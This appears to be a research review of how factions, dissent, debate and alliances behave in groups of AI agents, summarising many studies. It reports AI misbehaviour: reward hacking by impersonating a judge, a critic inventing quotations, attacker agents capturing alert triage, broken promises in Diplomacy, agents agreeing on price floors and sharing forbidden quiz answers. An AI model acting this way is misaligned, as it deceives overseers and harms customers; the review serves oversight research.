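The rule that worked against the lying scout would not solve the hidden-profile task. Two scouts can expose a liar only if they have seen the same thing, but a hidden fact is valuable because only one agent has it. If only agent 9 tested the shop under heavy traffic and saw orders disappear, the other eight may all honestly report that they saw no such problem. An agent that counts reports would then conclude that agent 9 is lying.

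The theory of withheld dissent suggests the same trade-off. In its equations, a mistaken minority can grow instead of a correct one if agents that reconsider become wrong more often than right. Discouraging dissent holds back both kinds of minority, so it makes a group harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

People deal with this partly by trusting some sources more than others. Courts, in Anthropic's example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Anthropic's agents had no equivalent, because they had no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remembered them.

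### Telling a useful minority from a capturing one

A minority that has found a real fault can usually give the other agents evidence they can check. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can publish the test that shows orders being lost, and agent 4 can run it without trusting any of them. Agent 4 also needs to read the test, because an attacker could write a misleading one, but checking a test is still much easier than judging three agents' honesty from their messages.

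A written explanation is much weaker evidence than a test, because an attacker can write one too. Some of Magistrali and Shani's attackers had the title "Senior alert-triage expert" and gave the same professional-sounding reason for every dismissal. Three such attackers raised dismissals by 21 percentage points when the honest agents could not see one another's reasons, but not at all when they could. But with six attackers and a slightly different alert, the attackers took over groups that saw genuine reasons an average of 39 rounds sooner than groups that saw random words of the same length. The honest agents' explanations had already made dismissal more common before the attack.

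It also helps to know what would change the minority's mind. No evidence would have changed the minds of De Marzo and colleagues' stubborn agents. But refusing to give in to a majority is not a bad sign in itself, since a correct minority has to do the same. The operator could ask agents 1, 2 and 3 in advance which test result would make them withdraw their objection, and then have another agent run the test. If the test loses no orders and the three keep objecting without a new reason, the others should give their next warning less weight. A hostile bloc could still pretend to be open-minded by giving way on matters it doesn't care about, so its record on important decisions is more informative.

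Finally, the minority should not be able to win by looking bigger than it is. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents respond to the opinions they see, whatever the group's actual makeup. In the earlier example, five stubborn agents would convert hardly anyone, but if each appeared three times in the list, they would have the same effect as 15. They could do this by posting more often or starting copies of themselves. An attacker could even show a single agent an invented list of peers, without any real group.

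Copies of an agent can be useful for repeating a test, but copies that cite the same result should not count as separate evidence. If agents 1, 2 and 3 all cite one run that lost an order, the group has one piece of evidence, and 30 more copies citing that run would add none. If agent 4 repeats the test on another machine and also loses an order, the group has new evidence, even though the minority has grown by only one agent.

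## Does adversarial debate show that organised opposition works?

In debates between AI agents, an opponent can help an outside judge catch mistakes, especially if the judge checks the opponent's claims. This is only indirect evidence about factions, because debaters have no allies and don't vote. Researchers also use "debate" for groups of agents that read one another's answers and revise their own, but most of the benefit in those groups comes from voting.

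### Two debaters and a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to assess directly. It has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
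5. Training rewards each agent for winning, so one agent's gain is the other's loss.

After training, developers can simply ask for an answer without holding a debate.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have picked Bali after Bob's first statement and Alaska after Alice's reply, so the debate has to continue until one side has nothing to add. By then the judge only has to check a fact about passports.

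The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose the online shop saved 990 of 1,024 test orders, but Alice claims it saved 1,000, and the judge has time to look up only one order. Alice has to say how many orders were saved in each half of the test. Her two numbers must add up to 1,000, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, they disagree about a single order, which the judge looks up. Irving and colleagues use this method to settle how many prime numbers there are below some large number.

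### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob wins that debate because he can count the orders himself. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can tell which part is false, even if both debaters know that one part is. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments appeared in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

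In the proposed solution, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a bug so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show which probability is unreasonable.

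The researchers proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in Bob's probabilities. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but at 99% each, it falls to about 37%. A slightly more doubtful Bob would defeat this argument even if it were correct. Alice would do better with a set of tests that still supports her conclusion if one or two prove unreliable.

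An earlier version of the paper defined this condition wrongly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The current version corrects the error. The result is purely theoretical, and real models may not find the strategies that the proof relies on.

### Do judges reach better verdicts?

Early experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so some of the benefit may have come from the judge learning what the text said.

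*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, each taking three turns of about 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the share of judges who picked the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, judges could question a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong. Their share of correct answers went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because this group started ten points ahead, the final gap of about nine points is a more cautious estimate of the benefit of having an opponent than the difference in how much each group changed.

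Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another brought no improvement.

AI judges benefited less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%), which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. On panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. This is some of the better evidence that a correct minority can persuade a mixed group more easily.

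People are also open to rhetorical tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical attempt would probably have less effect.

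### What a critic has to know

An opponent is useful only if it can see something the judge would miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with coding and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. When agents 1, 2 and 3 object to a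 design, the group will benefit only if they know something the others don't and somebody checks it.

One independent critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further argument added almost nothing. To find its errors, a group may therefore need a brief review by a good critic rather than a permanent opposition.

### Training with an opponent

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and the clearest test of that use comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Late in training, nearly all its answers contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising.

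The researchers then trained the same model to play both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. If Alice got a reward of 0.75, Bob got 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near its peak instead of falling. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed almost half the gap.

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, but he could earn rewards only by opposing Alice, so he learned to concede very rarely. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations. The method worked only because they limited his critiques to 150 words. Even then, it was helped by the use of maths problems, which have a right answer that a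 judge can work towards.

### Several agents revising together

In the other kind of debate, each agent answers a question alone, reads the others' answers, and answers again. No agent has a side to defend, and after a fixed number of rounds the agents vote instead of having a judge decide.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked whether the revising helps or only the voting. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief works like an urn of balls marked "right" and "wrong". To answer, the agent draws a ball at random and puts it back. It then adds one ball for each answer it has seen in that round, including its own. Its new belief in the right answer is

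(right balls + right answers seen) ÷ (all balls + all answers seen)

Suppose five agents each start with three right balls and two wrong ones, so each has a 60% chance of answering correctly. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Right answers among the five | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
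| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |

Weighted by how likely each new belief is, the average is still 60%. The agents may move towards the truth or away from it, but on average they get no closer, however many rounds they hold. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

Voting does help, because the majority is still right when only one or two of the five agents are wrong. If the agents vote on their first answers, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they revise once and then vote, this falls slightly, to 66.7%. They have all seen the same five answers by then, so their beliefs are correlated and a vote cancels out fewer mistakes.

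Choi and colleagues also tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy for two small models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without revising | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of revising, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of revising, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On Qwen, voting beat two rounds of revising only because of one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and revising 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, the two methods were about equal. So these results show that discussion added little, but not that it is generally harmful.

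### When discussion can beat a vote

The urn model leaves out most of what makes discussion useful, because its agents count every answer equally. A wrong guess persuades them as much as a careful proof. If right answers come with better reasons and agents recognise this, the average belief in the right answer can rise. If beliefs have no tendency to move towards the right answer, the net correction rate in Mansuri and colleagues' theory of withheld dissent is zero, which makes the critical withholding rate zero too.

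The model also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent it hears from. An agent that hears from better-informed agents can expect to improve. But Choi and colleagues proved that even when the members differ, a measure of the whole group's belief stays level on average, so mixing different agents isn't enough to improve the group if they only count answers.

Finally, the urn model does not represent the facts that agents hold. In hidden-profile tasks, where the shared facts mislead most agents, discussion can beat an early vote because agents can pass on facts that the others lack.

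Choi and colleagues tried to get agents to keep right answers for longer. In an ideal version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it, and accuracy on one set of logic questions rose from 50% to 68% after five rounds. Stubborn agents therefore improve the group's average belief when their answer is right, but would worsen it when their answer is wrong.

An operator who doesn't know the answer can't use that method, so the researchers also tried letting agents keep an answer that matched the majority's. This worked better than ordinary revising, but on average it didn't beat a vote on the agents' first answers. It also wouldn't help when three agents are right and six are wrong.

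### When there is no right answer

For some questions, the group should keep disagreeing. If a city wants to know how people with different values would see its housing policy, seven agents that all recommend the same thing are not much use. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) tested whether agents can keep representing the values a designer assigns them.

Three agents each argued for one of three policies, criticised the other two and defended their own. Seven others, each instructed to favour a value such as security, risk-taking or simplicity, then read the whole debate and ranked the policies. In one version, every agent ran on the same small model, and in the other, each of the seven ran on a different small model.

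Using different models reduced agreement on both topics. On child welfare, the most popular policy received an average of about 5.6 of the seven votes when all the agents shared a model and 4.5 when they used seven different models. On housing, the average fell from about 4.5 votes to 3.4, close to the minimum of three. With one model, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With seven, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, deregulation won three and five were ties. But the most generous child welfare policy still won 32 of 35 runs with seven models, compared with all 25 with one.

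The agents that ranked the policies never saw one another's views, so this experiment doesn't show whether different models would help a minority withstand pressure. The evidence on that comes from earlier designs that Sela abandoned. When agents saw everyone's criticisms, they switched to whichever option nobody had criticised. A single relevant counter-argument made some of them drop their assigned position. Sela calls this "debate capture" and found that models this small either ignored an objection or gave in completely. When Sela instead asked agents to reread their own reasoning and check it against their assigned value, none changed their vote in ten runs.

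Disagreement in the votes also didn't always reflect the assigned values. One agent was supposed to prioritise security but often argued about performance. A stronger model checked whether each agent's reasoning followed from its assigned value. Only about half of the pairs of values that should have conflicted had faithful reasoning on both sides. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at keeping to a role and considering objections. Even so, assigning three agents to speak for a minority doesn't ensure that its views are heard.

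### Disagreement inside one model

A single agent can also disagree with itself before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems. Compared with similar models without the same training in reasoning, these two more often wrote questions to themselves, changed perspective and challenged what they had just written ("Wait, that can't be right"). Evans and colleagues based their case for conflict among agents on this earlier work.

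To test whether this helps, the researchers found a feature inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that is active when someone in a conversation expresses surprise, as with "Oh!". Strengthening it raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results far more often, but the researchers estimate that checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the gain.

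In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers and the right format, and it began to question and contradict itself without any reward for doing so. Before this stage, they also trained some models on conversations between several characters and others on one character's reasoning about the same problems. The first group learned faster. After 40 steps of training, Qwen models in the first group solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% in the second.

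These results suggest that an agent can get some of the benefit of opposition without any opponents. But however many perspectives it reasons from, it can use only what it already knows. If only agent 9 saw the shop lose orders, agent 4 can't learn about the loss by arguing with itself.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an assigned devil's advocate works as well as a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes her experiment, in which each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also favoured a low amount. In some groups, another person argued for a high amount. Participants believed either that this person was sincere or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were written in advance and were identical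 in both cases, so only this belief differed.

The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held, while sincere dissent led them to consider other possibilities. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then compared the quantity and quality of people's solutions. Sincere dissent again worked better, even when people knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned position. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that a person who truly disagrees stimulates your thinking, whereas you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

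This is a point in favour of factions that form around a real objection, and against opponents that an operator appoints. It may not apply to AI agents, which might judge an argument the same way whoever makes it. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more convincing when they defended positions in line with their own beliefs. An operator could repeat Nemeth's experiment on the nine coding agents by having agent 9 give the same warning about lost orders in every run. In half of the runs, the operator would tell the others that agent 9 had been instructed to object.

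### How a debater differs from a faction

A debater argues for its side because the rules or rewards require it. The judge therefore learns nothing from the fact that it objects, only from what the objection says. When agents 1, 2 and 3 choose whether to object, the fact that they object can be a useful warning, as long as they don't object to everything. A faction that opposes whatever the others propose loses this advantage and becomes more like Bob.

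Debaters also have to convince a judge outside the debate. This gives them a motive to expose each other's faults, as Madison wanted rivals to do, but neither decides the verdict. When nine agents decide by vote, the members of a faction both argue and judge. Agent 2 can argue badly for agent 1's design, convince nobody, and still vote for it. The successful debate experiments are therefore better evidence for letting a faction argue its case to an operator than for letting it vote as a bloc.

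Each side in a judged debate usually has one debater and a limit on how much it can write, so running more copies of Bob wouldn't give his side more turns. Factions can recruit members, copy themselves and fill the shared channel, and Bob's success with long critiques suggests how much flooding the channel could distort a decision. If debate works only when someone keeps the two sides equal, its results are weak evidence about a contest between a faction of three agents and a faction of six.

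Most importantly, each debate ends once its question is decided. Irving and colleagues treat debates as separate games and point out that remembering past ones wouldn't change the best strategy, because neither debater can gain from doing the other a favour. In a group of nine agents, however, three can gain from helping one another and return favours later. Agent 2 may keep quiet about a fault in agent 1's code to preserve the alliance. None of these debates could reveal that problem, because a debater never has to criticise an ally.

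## When do alliances between agents hold together?

An alliance holds together as long as no member has a better option that others would accept. Sometimes every way of dividing the agents into alliances leaves someone with such an option, so alliances keep breaking up however well the agents reason. Alliances between language models also break up when the models' preferences between groups change. A stable alliance can still be bad for the whole group, because it may block every decision.

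### Divisions that no group wants to leave

Game theorists study this question with hedonic games, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A division of the agents into groups is "core stable" if it has no blocking group, which is a set of agents who would all rather be together than stay where they are. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) surveys the main results.

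Some games have no such division. Suppose A prefers B to C, B prefers C to A, and C prefers A to B. Each of them prefers any partner to being alone, and being alone to a group of three. There are only five ways to divide them:

| Division | Who breaks it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | Any one of them | Each would rather be alone |
| All three alone | Any two of them | Each would rather have a partner |
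| A with B, C alone | B and C | B prefers C to A, and C gains a partner |
| B with C, A alone | C and A | C prefers A to B, and A gains a partner |
| C with A, B alone | A and B | A prefers B to C, and B gains a partner |

The last three rows form a loop. B leaves A for C, C leaves B for A, and A leaves C for B, which brings back the original pair. Nobody has made a mistake, so smarter agents would go round the same loop. It ends only if something else keeps a pair together, such as a promise that B cannot break or a loss from switching that outweighs the gain.

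Other preferences guarantee a stable division. If all the agents rank the possible groups in the same order, the members of the top group will never want to leave it, and the same argument then applies to the agents that remain. A stable division also exists if every agent sees each of the others as a friend or an enemy, and mainly wants either as many friends or as few enemies in its group as possible. If agents befriend only those with their own label, as some did in the voting games, dividing by label would be very stable because each agent would be with all of its friends and none of its enemies.

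A different test, Nash stability, considers only agents that move alone. A division is Nash stable if no agent would rather be by itself or join another group, whether or not that group would accept the agent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are a pair, as are 3 and 4, and everyone dislikes groups of three. If agents 1 and 3 like each other best, neither gains by joining the other's pair, so the division is Nash stable. But both would gain by leaving together to form their own pair, so it isn't core stable.

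### How often language models settle down

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether language models reach Nash-stable divisions, in which no agent wants to change teams. They used six agents, two each running GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed teams to answer questions that needed maths, factual knowledge or logic. In each round, the agents compared their own team with the alternatives, and one agent could move. An episode ended when the agents reached a stable division, and it counted as unstable if they hadn't done so after 30 rounds.

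In the researchers' model, a team's value is based on the highest score any member has in each skill, with a coordination penalty that grows with the team's size. The members share this value equally. An agent reliably picks the team that gives it the larger share if the difference is more than ε, but it may pick either team if the difference is smaller. The researchers estimated ε at 0.14 for Claude, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama.

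Their first theorem guarantees that a Nash-stable division exists and that agents can find it. It makes four assumptions:

- Any two shares that differ at all differ by at least some amount δ.
- Any move that benefits the agent making it also raises the combined value of all the teams.
- Swapping a member for a more skilled one never makes a team worse.
- ε is less than half of δ.

Under these conditions, every move raises the combined value. That value cannot rise forever, so the agents eventually stop moving. But δ is estimated at about 0.08, so the conditions require ε to be below 0.04, and it is well above that for all three models.

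The second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability instead. It depends mostly on consistency, the chance that an agent gives the same answer when someone repeats the question. An agent that always prefers the wrong team can still settle down, but one that keeps changing its mind can't. With five close decisions, ten easy ones and a 90% chance that consistent agents reach a stable division, the minimum is

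0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The agents reached 73.2%, well above this minimum, so the result is compatible with the theorem but is not a demanding test of it. The 90% also came from the experiment. The theorem alone guarantees only about 38% for that step, which would lower the minimum to about 15%.

The researchers ran 400 episodes for each of six ways of choosing teams, or 2,400 in all.

| How agents chose teams | Nash-stable episodes |
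|---|---|
| Random assignment | 28.3% |
| A direct question about preferences | 41.8% |
| Joining whichever team offered the largest immediate share | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Several lines of reasoning, then a majority vote | 62.7% |
| "Coalition-of-Thought" | 73.2% |

In Guo and colleagues' method, Coalition-of-Thought, an agent lists each team's skills, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each team would do, considers the effort of coordinating, and only then states a preference. This raised consistency to 0.86, from 0.64 when agents were asked directly. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than good judgment. But the methods that made agents more consistent also improved their judgment almost in step, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

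Groups were stable less often as they grew, falling from 82.3% of the time with four agents to 57.2% with ten. The most stable groups were not the most accurate. Groups running only on Claude were stable more often than mixed groups (81.2% versus 73.2% of the time) but scored lower for accuracy (0.74 versus 0.81).

These rates describe what the agents said they preferred, which may not have been good for them. By the researchers' formula, every agent should have worked alone, yet teams averaged about two members. The first GPT-4 agent, for instance, would get about 0.57 by itself and at most 0.19 in any team. The researchers also didn't check whether several agents wanted to leave together. And since each team existed for only one question, the study provides little evidence about how long a faction would last.

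### Returned votes and broken promises

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) followed alliances over five rounds among agents running on ten open-weight models. The agents wrote laws for problems such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. Proposals earned ten points for winning and five each if the vote was undecided.

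The researchers looked for alliances in the votes using three measures. Reciprocity is how often an agent votes for someone who voted for it in the previous round. The switching rate is how often an agent joins or leaves the winning side between rounds. Bloc stability is the share of the remaining rounds an agent spends on the winning side after first joining it.

| Measure | One model | Mixed models |
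|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Switching rate | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Bloc stability | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Agent changed its vote between rounds | 43% | 72% |

Agents in groups of one model also tended to vote for themselves more. Llama 2 agents did so 87% of the time.

Copies of one model returned each other's votes more often than agents in mixed groups did, but much of this gap may come from group size rather than loyalty. The single-model groups had five agents and the mixed groups had ten, so an agent voting at random would return a vote about 20% of the time in the single-model groups and 10% in the mixed ones. Bloc stability, which should measure loyalty more directly, was almost the same in both.

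Hota and Jokinen write that agents betrayed one another's trust, but they do not measure betrayal separately. An agent that stops voting for an ally may have seen a better proposal. A broken promise is clearer evidence of betrayal, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked promises in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 about 51%, with two other models in between. All four broke 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral.

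Some of these betrayals may have been blunders, because the models often gave orders that the game rejected, and failing to act counted as breaking a promise. The pattern still suggests that an alliance is safer when it only requires its members to leave each other alone. Agents 1 and 2 may find it easier to keep a promise not to oppose each other's designs than a promise to spend a day testing them.

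Allies can also disagree about what a promise means. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), some models treated public announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. When these models played together, some consistently gained at others' expense, and the mismatch persisted over ten rounds.

### Can a shared belief hold a faction together?

A faction based on a shared belief holds together only while its members keep that belief. Language models often don't, because their training rewards them for being agreeable. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), the longer agents running on a small Llama model debated, the closer their positions became.

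In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel simulated the negotiations that followed the 2019 Flemish election. They thought prompts would be too weak to keep agents partisan, so they trained a separate version of Gemma 3 for each party. Each version first learned to answer questions in its party's voice, using the party's manifesto, and then learned to prefer those answers to neutral ones or ones from an opposing ideology. During the negotiations, the software also gave each agent relevant passages from its party's manifesto and treated them as limits on what it could concede.

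The agents negotiated for four rounds on each of 22 topics. About 57% of the provisions in the final agreements came from a party's manifesto, either intact or in a weaker form, so the parties kept much of what they wanted. The broker that drafted the agreements needed training too, because in early tests an untrained one favoured moderate parties even when it knew each party's voting power.

But Van Mulders and colleagues didn't compare their agents with untrained ones that had only a prompt, so they haven't shown whether the party agents needed training or whether the manifesto passages would have been enough.

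Evidence from other models suggests that a prompt is sometimes enough to keep an agent in its assigned role, without training. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had models write a constitution for AI agents while playing several characters. Half of the sessions included a would-be ruler called the Hegemon. With only a prompt, the Hegemon voted against 94% of provisions on Z-AI's model, but on Mistral and Elephant Alpha it voted for every provision. The Hegemons on those two models had made cooperative proposals before the debate began, so they had not given in to pressure. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) similarly found that DeepSeek-R1 was poor at playing assigned party members.

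An operator who tells agents 1, 2 and 3 to believe in small services may get a lasting faction with one model and three agents that go along with the majority with another. Training would probably make the faction firmer, but also less responsive to evidence than one that formed because its members saw orders disappear.

### When firm alliances block the group

Suppose the nine coding agents form three blocs of three, each with its own favourite design, and every agent is in the bloc it likes best. The division is core stable, since nobody wants to leave, but the group isn't stable in the sense of reaching decisions. A design needs five votes and each gets three, so the group can't choose one unless two agents leave their bloc to join another.

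A leader needed seven votes in Del Giudice and colleagues' games. In a design with that requirement, a single united bloc could stop everything. Ricaud and Galushko's Hegemon had only one vote of six under majority rule, and its presence had no measurable effect on the themes of the finished constitutions.

Unstable alliances have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. If A, B and C decide by majority, any pair can outvote the third, but the agent left out can always tempt one of the pair away. No pair stays in control for long, which helps the group resist capture and gives losers the chance of winning later that Madison's argument requires. But each new pair may undo what the last one decided.

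Deadlock alone doesn't show that a group has firm alliances. In Hota and Jokinen's mixed groups, a quarter of the rounds ended without a winner even though agents changed their votes most of the time. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none had a reason to prefer any particular number. Groups often failed, usually because they stalled or ran out of time, and larger groups failed more often.

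A few disruptive agents make this worse. A classic result in computer science shows that a suitable procedure can bring the honest members of a group to agreement even if B other members may send any message they like, provided the group has at least 3B + 1 members. A group of nine can therefore cope with two such members but not necessarily three. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language models could fail to agree even well within this limit. A sincere faction tells every agent the same thing, so it is less disruptive than the theory's worst case. But if agents 1, 2 and 3 were willing to tell different agents different things, nine agents would be too few for the guarantee.

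## When do factions lead to collusion or open conflict?

Agents tend to collude when they can all gain from an agreement that harms someone else, and to fight when their goals cannot all be met. Neither outcome requires a faction, and most of the agents in these experiments had no lasting allies. But a faction is likely to have a private channel, which makes collusion easier. Reducing the risk of conflict can also increase the risk of collusion, because agents that are good at reaching agreements can use that skill to end a fight or to start a cartel.

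### Why competition should keep prices low

Price-fixing is one of the easier kinds of collusion to measure, because economists can calculate what prices should be without it. In the Bertrand pricing game, several sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10, and set their prices at the same time. The seller with the lowest price gets the sale, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share it.

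Suppose three sellers all charge 16. The profit on a sale is 6, so each earns 2 per round on average. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 wins the sale and earns 5.99. The others then have the same reason to undercut that price, and the price falls close to 10, where another cut would bring no profit.

If the game continues for many rounds, the sellers may do better by leaving the price at 16. Suppose that undercutting starts a price war that wipes out all later profits. The seller that undercuts earns 5.99 once, while a seller that sticks to 16 earns 2 every round and is ahead after three rounds. With eight sellers, each one's share is only 0.75, so it takes eight rounds for patience to pay off. In general, if a seller values each round's profit at δ times the previous round's, n sellers can keep the price up only if

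δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so larger groups should find it harder to collude.

### Price floors by the third round

In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game with costs of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

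The price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because competing sellers would also end up at the same price, about 10. Anthropic counts the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far above 10 the prices were.

Collusion was less common in a similar game in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Three sellers with costs of 10 played for ten rounds, and each could send messages that the other two saw. The researchers counted a run as collusive if the selling price kept rising or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt also told sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it gave them a patient personality as well. Five runs per prompt are too few to show which wording is safer, but they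 show that sellers with the same costs and rules don't always collude.

### A faction or identical reasoning?

A cartel that includes every seller is a faction only if we count the customers it harms as part of the group. Anthropic's agents made an agreement when they had a private channel, but without one they may just have had the same idea independently.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows that sellers running the same model can settle on the same price without communicating, even when that price hurts them all. In each market, four sellers set prices for 200 rounds without exchanging messages. The study used the cheapest models from four companies. Customers didn't all go to the cheapest seller, so a small price cut won only some of the others' sales. Each unit cost 1.00, and the sellers would have earned most as a group by charging about 2.05. All 220 Gemini sellers opened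 at 3.00, and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stuck at 3.00. At that price, each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, but the agents described the situation as stable cooperation.

Copies of a model can also look like a faction because they think alike. In *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026), agents took a quiz whose rules forbade them to share answers. They could post on a shared wiki, but could find a page only by guessing its title. Copies of one model tended to think of the same titles, so they found and used one another's answers, and did so more often in larger groups. In groups that mixed two models, agents mostly found answers from their own model, and shared less overall than the average of the two unmixed groups. An observer reading a mixed group's logs would therefore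 see two blocs, even though the agents couldn't see who had written a page and hadn't been told that copies of themselves were playing.

Similar reasoning doesn't always lead copies to cooperate. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, it led them all to betray one another at the same time. To test whether sellers are a faction, an operator could have one member of the suspected group and one outsider make the same price cut. A faction would probably punish the outsider more, while agents that merely think alike would treat both cuts the same way.

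### What happens in mixed markets

Lee also put different models in the same market. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where 0% is the profit they would earn under competition and 100% is the most they could earn together. A negative figure means they earned less than they would have under competition. The last column averages results from markets where every seller ran on the same model.

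| Models in the mixed market | Gain captured | Average of their unmixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
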